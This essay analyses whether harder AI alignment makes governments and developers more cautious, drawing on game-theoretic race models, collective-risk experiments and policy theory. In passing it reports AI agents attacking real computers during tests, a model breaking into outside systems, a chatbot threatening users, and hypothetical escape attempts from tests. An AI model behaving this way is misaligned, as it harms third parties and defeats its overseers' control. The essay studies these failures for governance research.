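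Institutions can partly solve this problem by starting with rules that produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points that AI researchers from around the world agree on, recommends that policymakers set up systems for leading developers to report what researchers need to know. Such rules can help even if lawmakers guess wrong about which danger will matter most. But developers can report only what they have noticed, and they may withhold some of that, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

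Wei Dai suggested an alternative to explaining every obscure problem, which is to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers understand. Leaders would then know that solving every problem on their list does not make a system safe. A regulator might demand positive evidence of safety, or more time than the known problems require. But it is hard to know when to stop demanding more, since unknown problems could justify a delay of one year or of fifty. A company that wants to release a system can also always say that it has fixed every problem anyone has named.

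### Failures that outsiders understood

The AI incidents of 2026 are evidence that institutions can clearly see some dangerous behaviour. When the UK AI Security Institute discovered that models had attacked real targets during its tests, it published a 35-page report within a week, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. Members of Congress demanded urgent action after similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Even the institute's later research into the model's reasoning reached ordinary readers. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explained that the model had justified its attacks with reasoning biased towards finishing the task, which people can recognise as wrong without knowing how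 a neural network works.

These failures were easy to recognise partly because they affected other people's computers, but companies still did not catch all of them quickly. The Israeli news site ynet cites a Reuters report that an early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January and that Anthropic discovered this only in August, even though it had already carried out a review. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would nearly double twice in those seven months. We also can't tell from the incidents people noticed how many they missed.

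Outsiders also understood what the models did much better than why they did it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. A company can prevent a repeat by cutting its tests off from the internet, which politicians can understand and inspectors can check, but this doesn't address whatever made the model attack. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledged that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. If leaders mistake better containment for a full solution, they will fix the legible part of the problem and release the system with the illegible part intact, as Wei Dai predicts.

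### Which kinds of difficulty are visible?

Whether institutions notice that alignment is hard depends on what makes it hard.

| What makes alignment hard | What leaders and regulators are likely to see |
| --- | --- |
| Known failures keep coming back after repairs, as with jailbreaks | Repeated failures, in tests and in public use |
| The work is long and expensive | Delays and rising costs |
| People cannot check what the system produces | Good scores that may mean nothing |
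| The flaw appears only in more capable systems, or only outside tests | Little or nothing until late |

The difficulties in the first two rows can occur anywhere in the middle of Martin's ten-point scale. The mobilisation hypothesis is plausible there, if leaders respond to what they see. The other two difficulties become more common towards the top of the scale, where an unsafe system can pass even realistic trials. This shift probably begins before level 8, because people may lose the ability to check a system's work while most of its failures are still easy to spot.

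## Does greater danger make rivals race or cooperate?

People who see a danger may still take the risk if they expect a rival to get ahead by taking it. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or take less care because a rival might get there first. The compounding hypothesis implies that harder alignment increases this pressure, while the mobilisation hypothesis implies that the shared danger reduces it. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can produce either result, as a small example shows.

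### A game for two rivals

Two equally capable rivals, either companies or countries, are trying to build the same very powerful AI. Each can race or pause, where pausing means taking every precaution even though this is slower. A safe win is worth 1 to a rival, a safe loss 0.5, and a catastrophe 0 to both. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, and a winner that raced avoids one with probability *s*, so the danger is 1 − *s*.

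The table shows what a player can expect at three levels of danger.

| Danger | Both pause | Player races alone | Player pauses alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

At 10% danger, each player does better by racing whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, racing gives 0.86 and pausing gives 0.75. If the rival races, racing gives 0.68 and pausing gives 0.51. Both players therefore race and get 0.68, although they would have got 0.75 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 80% danger, each player does better by pausing whatever the rival does. At 40%, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

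If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.9*s* + 0.05 and pausing is worth 0.75, so racing is better only when the danger is below about 22%. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.75*s* and pausing is worth 0.1 + 0.45*s*, so racing is better only when the danger is below about 67%. Whatever the rival does, then, racing is better below 22% and pausing is better above 67%. Between those thresholds, a player should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence required falls quickly as the danger rises, from 83% at 25% danger to 33% at 40% danger and only about 6% at 60% danger.

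The worst outcomes are therefore at intermediate levels of danger. Below 22% danger, both players race, and the chance of catastrophe equals the danger. Between 22% and 67%, two players who distrust each other can still end up racing, with a chance of catastrophe of up to 67%. Above 67%, both pause and the chance is zero.

### What else changes when alignment is harder

These thresholds depend on how much better winning is than losing. If the loser gets 0 instead of 0.5, racing is always the better choice up to a danger of about 44%, and pausing is always the better choice only above 80%. If the loser gets as much as the winner, rivals have no reason to race at any level of danger.

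The size of the prize for winning an AI race is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that the winner may not come to dominate the loser, since a rival could steal the AI model or sabotage the data centres, and a very rapid leap in ability might leave no human in control. They also think racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, though a player whose rival races still does better by racing too. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so they illustrate the argument's implications but don't measure how likely it is to be right.

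Harder alignment also changes how much speed a developer gives up by being careful, which is one form of Dung and Mai's "safety tax". In the game, a lone racer has a 90% chance of winning because its careful rival is slower. The table varies that chance, with a safe loss again worth 0.5.

| Chance that a lone racer wins | Racing always pays below a danger of | Pausing always pays above a danger of |
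| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 8% | 11% |
| 75% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% | 67% |
| 99% | 25% | 96% |

Harder alignment encourages restraint by raising the danger, but it also encourages racing by making precautions take longer. Suppose that in an easy world the danger is 20% and careful developers lose little speed, so a lone racer wins only 60% of the time. Both rivals pause. Now suppose that in a hard world the danger is 50%, but precautions take so long that a lone racer wins 99% of the time. Mutual racing is now stable, even though the danger is much greater.

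*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of AI competition in which safety reduces a team's chance of winning. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. When two teams know each other's capabilities and regard losing as being as bad as disaster, the chance of disaster is 42% if capability varies twice as much as safety can. The chance rises to 67% if capability varies only as much as safety can, because reducing safety then does more to help a team win.

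Players also act on how much danger they believe there is. If the danger is really 70% but both players think it is 15%, they race, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. If both knew the truth, they would pause. If only one knows, that player pauses, but its rival races and wins 90% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 63%. Making a safety problem clear to one company may therefore do little good until its rivals understand it too.

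### Does a worse catastrophe deter a race?

A catastrophe can become more likely or more destructive. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making it more destructive does not make people more careful once a race is under way.

Tan's players decide whether to deploy a very capable AI now or let a rival deploy first. The one that deploys pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth *V*. With probability 1 − π, the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

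- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player therefore prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose that deploying reduces a player's payoff by 1 and is 80% likely to be safe. Going first is better than letting the rival go first if the prize is worth more than 1.25. But it is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is worth more than 3.75 when a catastrophe means a loss of 10, or more than 26.25 when it means a loss of 100. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to the higher threshold the "suicide region". With a prize of 10 and a catastrophe loss of 100, a player expects to lose 13 by going first and 20 by letting its rival go first, so it deploys.

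Only the size of the catastrophe cancels out. Its probability still matters, because a system that is less likely to be safe is a less valuable prize. If the chance of a safe deployment falls from 80% to 20%, players wait until the prize is worth 5 instead of 1.25. But if a catastrophe means a loss of 10, the prize that would justify the risk rises from 3.75 to 45. The players' threshold rises fourfold when it should rise twelvefold. This matches the compounding hypothesis, which predicts that players become more cautious as danger grows but fall further short of the caution it warrants.

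Tan also finds a case in which a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, going first reduces the player's expected loss by 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The player would go first even if the AI were otherwise worth nothing to it, and the incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan points out that leaders of several AI companies have justified competing by saying they would be more careful than others.

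Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their payoffs have the same form as in the worked game, but they fix the danger of racing at 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how bad a catastrophe would be. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas and the values in their main example imply that both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, mutual racing and a mutual moratorium are both stable.

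When one country is well ahead, they find a further outcome they call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to win. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, Subversion occurs when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. A moderate rise in fear could therefore make the safer competitor pause while the more reckless one keeps racing.

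The disagreement with Tan arises because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if a player waits, while Roussel and colleagues let both countries wait. Both results appear in the worked game if a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each player instead of 0. At 10% danger, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.86 − 0.09*C*, while mutual pausing is still worth 0.75, so a player does better by pausing too if *C* is above about 1.2. Against a rival that races, the risk of catastrophe lowers a player's expected payoff by 0.1*C* if it also races and by 0.09*C* if it pauses. Because these losses are nearly equal, pausing is better only if *C* exceeds 17.

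Tan defends this assumption by saying that a rival will accelerate by default once the race has begun. That is plausible in the last weeks before deployment but less so years earlier, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that no competitor is certain to race regardless of what happens. If a country races because it expects its rival to, it may convince the rival to race too.

An existing agreement makes waiting safer. In Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware that could verify how AI chips are used, two powers have already agreed to restrain AI development, and each considers cheating. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1, and of both catastrophe and losing the race at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a power gains by cheating only if it is at least 74% sure of winning. If winning is worth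 2, that falls to 56%, but raising the danger to 33% brings it back to about 75%. With a prize of 1.5, no chance of winning is high enough once the danger passes 33%. (The paper misprints the formula for this last cutoff, but the condition it is derived from gives 33%.)

Aarne and Petrie concede that a government would probably rather be dominated by a rival country than destroyed by AI. Their model treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which makes cheating look somewhat less attractive than it is.

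Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the ratio in their model, since a government can found an institute without believing that its loss from a catastrophe would be 1.6 times its gain from winning. They acknowledge that a moratorium currently seems unlikely.

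### Slowing down together

Real developers can change speed in response to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this to find out when profit-seeking companies would choose pacing, or limiting the speed of AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Company leaders' calls for pacing in September 2026 prompted the work.

In the model, each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. When the most capable AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that ends both companies' profits could happen at any moment. The risk grows or stays the same as the AI gets further ahead. If the companies advance at exactly the speed of safety research, there is no risk.

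What happens depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters would occur in a race. (Because the hazard can change during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.) It also depends on how strongly a company's own capability raises its profit, α, and how strongly its rival's capability lowers it, β. They prove that:

- if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not
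- if the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable
- if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not

The lower limit depends on how much profit growth both companies give up by pacing. If the hazard is below that limit, both would earn more by racing together, so they race even if they trust each other completely. In the worked game, by contrast, both players regret a race. The public may still regret this one, because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

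The upper limit is higher because a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing also loses its lead. Between the limits, both companies do better if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In that range, the threat of a permanent race can sustain an agreement in which each company paces until it sees the other break away.

Greater danger therefore favours cooperation, but slower safety research favours racing. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is constant. If safety research moves at 90% of maximum speed, the limits are 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.3 makes racing unstable. If it moves at 50% of maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the same hazard makes permanent pacing impossible. The hazard would then have to exceed 1 to rule out racing. A world where alignment is hard probably has both a higher hazard and slower safety research, and the hazard has to rise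 a lot to outweigh the slowdown.

Whether companies cooperate also depends on when they learn how hard the problem is. Systems that are already too capable to be safe remain dangerous during a pause. If safety research is far behind, the pause would be long and risky, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the leading company would rather keep racing. A warning that would have led to cooperation if it had come earlier can therefore arrive after cooperation has stopped being worthwhile.

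*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies might develop AI when competing than if they chose a pace together. In the main scenario, three laboratories go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

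Two forces cause the difference. Each laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the group, and each improves its odds of winning the prize by going faster. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes these forces. The contest accounts for 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace.

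Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that laboratories race at that speed. The model can therefore show how far a race might fall short of what the laboratories need, given those assumptions, but it doesn't test whether greater danger would slow them down.

### Does it help to know what a rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to cases where capability varies twice as much as safety can. At full hostility, a team considers a rival's success as bad as disaster, and at half hostility, it considers that success half as bad.

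| What teams know | Two teams, full hostility | Two teams, half hostility | Five teams, full hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

If two fully hostile teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add half a point of risk, so both teams take full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, and it sometimes wins against an even weaker rival. When both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one takes only as many precautions as it can without being overtaken by a rival that takes none. Three times out of four, the rival is close enough to force some cut in safety.

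Fudenberg and Koh come to the opposite conclusion about hidden capabilities. They assume that rivals see a company's progress only when it releases a model, after a fixed delay, so a company that breaks a pacing agreement can build a lead before its rival notices. At low hazards, pacing fails however short the delay. At intermediate hazards, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high hazards it survives any delay.

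Pacing can withstand more secrecy when the danger is greater. Raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets it withstand a delay about seven times as long, assuming the profit figures used above, safety research at half speed, and the discount rate from the paper's examples.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. Knowing who is ahead helps them judge how much safety they can cut, but they have made no promises that this knowledge could help enforce. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep adjusting, so each can respond when the other speeds up. Publishing capability rankings might therefore make a race worse if there is no agreement, while inspections could help sustain an agreement that already exists. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside companies, as METR's did at Anthropic. But for this to sustain pacing, rivals would have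 to see the results, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed.

Tan expects monitoring to help for a while and then fail. A company that can see its rival is years from success has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. With a deployment cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe that costs 10, a 40% share would make companies wait as long as is best for them jointly.

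The models disagree because they give players different options and mean different things by danger.

| Model | If a player holds back | What gets worse | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its rival may overtake it | Caution costs more ground | Teams take fewer precautions |
| Tan | Its rival deploys | The catastrophe is larger | None, or a faster race if players trust only themselves |
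| Roussel and colleagues | Its rival may also pause | The catastrophe is larger | A moratorium becomes stable |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival can see this and respond | The hazard is higher | Pacing becomes stable |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival can see this and respond | Safety research is slower | Racing becomes stable |

### Experiments on shared danger

Experiments can partly test whether people respond to danger as these models assume. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability they knew in advance. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

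| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money per student if nobody contributes | Money kept if all contribute equally | Groups that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

Greater danger produced more cooperation, as the mobilisation hypothesis predicts, but the amount of cooperation groups needed also depended on the risk. At 10% risk, contributing was worth less on average than giving nothing, so missing the target was not a mistake. At 90% risk, reaching the target was worth five times as much as giving nothing, and half of the groups still missed it. Groups therefore cooperated most when the danger was greatest, but that was also when they most clearly failed to do what the danger required.

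At 90% risk, the students needed to trust each other. No student could fund the target alone, so contributing made sense only if others did too. Later experiments changed the conditions for building that trust. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 or 11 people played a similar game, and some could exchange simple messages, which helped. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which players started with between €20 and €60 and the burden was shared unfairly. AI developers are unequal too, and may disagree about who should slow down most.

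### Not knowing where the danger begins

The students in Milinski's experiment knew that €120 would make them safe, but nobody knows how much restraint would be enough with AI. This threshold uncertainty is different from uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested uncertainty about the size of a loss separately from uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it. Students played in groups of ten, and each stood to lose about €15 if their group's contributions fell short of the threshold. When players knew the threshold was 150 tokens, most groups avoided the loss, and not knowing exactly how large the loss would be made little difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 tokens, cooperation collapsed.

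A simplified version shows why. Suppose that ten people will each lose €15 unless their total contributions reach a threshold, and the group has collected €149. If everybody knows that the threshold is €150, one more euro saves its giver €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €200, one more euro lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the giver and €1.50 to the whole group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a problem of trust back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit if everyone gave more, but each person does better by keeping the euro.

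In this example, self-interest is enough again once the threshold is known to within €15. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for this kind of dividing line in a 2014 follow-up. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large. A modest reduction in uncertainty may therefore change nothing, even if a further reduction of the same size would change behaviour sharply.

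Showing governments how much restraint would prevent an AI catastrophe may be more useful than persuading them that one would be terrible. Better evidence about the effects of restraint is hardest to get where people cannot check what AI systems produce.

If governments do not know whether six months or ten years of restraint is needed, each has an incentive to do little. Doing little is enough in an easy world but not in a hard one, so this threshold uncertainty is more harmful in hard worlds even if it is equally large in both.

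The finding also weakens the most hopeful formal model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies always know exactly what safety research can handle, and they can keep their progress at that limit. Real companies would have to argue about where the limit is, and each would have a commercial reason to claim it is further ahead. An agreement could specify a limit, but countries endorse a climate target and then act as if the danger did not exist, a pattern Barrett and Dannenberg designed their experiment partly to explain.

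### From students to states and companies

A student who risks €40 is in a very different position from a government that risks its country's survival. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they also attract lobbying and give participants more reason to deceive each other. The exact success rates are therefore weak evidence about AI. Differences between versions of the same game are better evidence, because one condition changed while the stakes and the kind of participant stayed the same.

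The students also decided for themselves, while presidents and chief executives answer to voters and shareholders. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment with 630 students, some of whom chose representatives to play for their group at 90% risk. Its main finding is that people tend to choose representatives who make others carry the burden. Voters who want their government to beat China may put it under similar pressure.

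Cooperation was in some ways harder in the experiments than it might be between states, because the students were anonymous strangers who could not sign contracts, inspect each other or impose sanctions. They were also in groups of six or ten, while the leading AI developers are few enough to negotiate directly.

Other features made cooperation easier. The experimenters announced the danger, and everybody had reason to believe them, whereas AI developers disagree about whether there is a serious danger. More importantly, the students shared a danger and were tempted to let others pay, but they could not win anything by getting ahead of each other. A prize for coming first is the main reason to race in every model above. Even without such a prize, half of the groups facing a 90% risk failed.

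## Can visible failures push governments to act?

Milinski's students knew how dangerous their game was before it began, but governments more often learn about a danger when something goes wrong. If harder alignment problems cause more visible failures, and governments act on the failures they see, governance should be strongest in the scenarios where alignment is hardest and governance is most needed.

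### The case for expecting a response

People who forecast disasters often leave out what other people will do to prevent them. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this error "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. For example, Karl Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Others predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that computers would fail in the year 2000 because many stored years as two digits (the "Y2K" bug). Schubert argued that most of these predictions could have come true if people had not worked hard to prevent that.

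One cause of the bias is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that people confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says that a river will flood a town next spring may mean only that it will if nobody builds a levee. If the town builds one and there is no flood, the statement was still right as a warning, even though it would have been wrong as a prediction.

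Readers objected that it is easy to pick examples where disaster was averted. People also foresaw the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries but didn't prevent them. One reader doubted that the Cold War counts as a success, since it included several close calls and ended in a Soviet collapse that surprised almost everyone. Settling this would take a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody in the discussion had. Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, and that other reasons could outweigh it.

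Schubert also suggested that people sleepwalk into some dangers much more often than others, and that forecasters don't distinguish enough between the two kinds. Sleepwalking is more likely when people can't see a disaster coming in time, or can't do much about it even when they do. On this view, optimism is most justified for public, repeated failures such as jailbreaks, and least justified for flaws that appear only in very capable systems.

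There are reasons to expect at least some visible failures. Companies now retrain and replace their models every few months, so a misaligned model may act too early because it could lose its goals if it waits. Early writers on AI safety often assumed instead that such a system would hide its goals until it was strong enough to win. Models are also far better at some tasks than others, and one that overestimates its abilities may fail in public.

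Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a strategy that depends on institutions responding to evidence of danger. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. In its intermediate scenarios, a large scientific effort can prevent a possible catastrophe. In its pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would then try to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and alert the world's institutions so that they could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. If alignment were only close to unsolvable, the world might halt AI progress while safety research continued.

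This strategy would use failed alignment research as evidence for government action. Anthropic wants both better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure its safety. If every technique failed but the measurements were reliable, the results could persuade outsiders. If the measurements failed too, the research would appear to have succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged this risk, writing that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, and that signs of them may be "sudden and hard to spot". It therefore planned to assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

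The strategy also requires a company to tell governments that nobody can make its main product safe. Rivals would have a commercial reason to dispute the evidence, and Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep looking for a fix. Anthropic also expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence that they are dangerous, so somebody would have to build them before governments could be warned convincingly.

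### How an event becomes a law

In an influential 1984 book, John Kingdon argued that an alarming event leads to a new policy only if officials are paying attention to the problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and politicians have the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. When these conditions are all met at once, a "policy window" opens, but most windows close without a major change. Attention tends to move on before anybody can design a solution from scratch, so the proposal usually has to exist before the event.

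Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, connect problems to proposals. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, describes them as indispensable in Kingdon's theory. They advocate a proposal or idea, often for years, and use a crisis to bring it to politicians who are suddenly willing to listen.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to sudden, rare and harmful events so that researchers could study them systematically. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined natural disasters and industrial accidents, and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda. They could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to expand the issue or contain it. If an AI agent broke into a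 hospital's computers, for example, a safety group might say that companies cannot control their models, while the developer might blame one badly configured test.

Getting a problem onto the agenda is only an early step toward a good law. Birkland (2018) called for caution about the idea that events hasten policies addressing the real problem. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one obstacle, the "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Policy can then stay the same for decades until the monopoly breaks down. AI companies have similar control when they decide what counts as a safe model and which outsiders may examine it.

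Preparation can matter more than the event itself. Suppose every serious incident gets officials' attention, but only half occur when politicians are willing to act, and only a quarter occur when a suitable proposal is ready. If these conditions are independent, one incident in eight leads to a law. If advocates had proposals ready for every likely incident, one in two would.

Technical difficulty affects which policies governments can propose. After an air crash, a regulator can order airlines to replace a faulty part because engineers know how to make a sound one. A legislature can't usefully order companies to align very capable AI if nobody knows how. It can only require restraint, such as slower development or a halt, which costs far more and creates more opponents. So even if harder alignment causes more incidents and opens more policy windows, it leaves fewer inexpensive proposals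 for governments to adopt.

### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Soares treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of whether governments respond to warnings, and concluded in 2022 that they had failed. In early 2021, Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. One goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them.

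That should have been an easy case. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments paid for much of the research, and in Soares's view hardly anyone had a stake in it except a few scientists who found it interesting. Yet he thought that advocates of better pandemic policy had achieved almost nothing. AI is a harder case, because it has enormous economic interests behind it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expected governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot therefore had to explain why advocates would be so much more effective than they had been after COVID-19.

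Soares considered the reply that these advocates were too junior, and that some of them would be senior officials in 20 years. Soares had some sympathy with this but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference, and asked why they should have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

One critic listed cases in which governments had acted strongly, including fixing the Y2K bug, tracking asteroids, the American programme to secure former Soviet weapons, and the response to the September 11 attacks in 2001. Some of these responses came before any disaster. The critic thought that action depends on factors such as whether the danger could affect decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether options are ready to use. The response to COVID-19 might be weak evidence of how governments would respond to a danger that differs in these respects.

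Another objection was that Soares was generalising from a single case. A government is large and varied enough to do one difficult thing well and an easier thing badly. The person who made this point still gave only about a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about advanced AI.

Readers also asked how hard anyone had tried. One complained that nobody had listed the campaigns or policy papers behind the supposed effort. Another described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness got into President Biden's main spending plan and was then removed. Its supporters had enough influence to put it on the agenda but not to protect it from competing interests. A reader in Britain had found it easy to influence pandemic policy there. Someone who works on institutions noted that activists commonly allow six to ten years for a significant reform. A year or two of work by newcomers was therefore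 a weak test of what a well-organised campaign could do.

A defender of Soares accepted the examples of success but argued that AI needs a better response than any government has ever given to anything. On this view, COVID-19 matters because it may have been the last comparable chance to find out whether outsiders can get a government to perform that well. The defender quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, on why nuclear weapons were easier to control. Uranium is hard to obtain, and bombs don't produce increasing amounts of gold up to an unpredictable point at which they ignite the atmosphere. In Yudkowsky's analogy, AI developers gain more as they approach a disastrous threshold, but they don't know where it is.

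This rejoinder works only if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, a response as good as the one to Y2K might be enough. The argument therefore gives reason to think that governments' usual performance falls short when a problem demands much more, but not that they respond more weakly to harder problems. That shortfall alone can make governance fail more often when alignment is hard, as the earlier example with random scores showed.

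September 11 also shows that a government can respond to a disaster by acting on something barely related to it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials already wanted to do that and used the opportunity. They think politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but only if people in government already favoured a ban.

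### When does an incident count as a warning?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often say they will worry once there is a warning shot. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the essayist Gwern argued that this is circular, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or else people would call it a disaster, so anyone who is not already worried can call it a minor bug.

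Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney could not carry out the threats. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people made jokes and songs about it. Gwern expects AI's first attempts at deception or escape to look just as clumsy, and compares them to a small child's threats. Adults find those funny because they are confident that the child will grow out of making them.

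The same event can even make people less worried. Suppose three people each think there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous, and then one such system tries to escape from a test and fails. The first thinks a failed attempt is three times as likely if the AI is dangerous, and raises the estimate to 25%. The second thinks a harmless AI is just as likely to make a failed attempt because of a bug, and stays at 10%. The third thinks a dangerous AI would probably have succeeded, so a failed attempt is three times as likely if the AI is harmless, and lowers the estimate to about 4%.

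Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of earlier near misses. Because nothing bad followed, people concluded each time that they could safely carry on. Gwern expects the same with AI, since companies have a strong incentive to treat a near miss as reassurance.

Agreeing in advance on what counts as a warning could reduce this problem. A regulator might specify, for example, that any attempt by a model to copy itself out of a test triggers a delay. People would then argue about what such an attempt means before they knew whose product would be delayed. They could still dispute whether the event had happened, or rewrite the rule afterwards, but they would find it harder to dismiss the event as meaningless.

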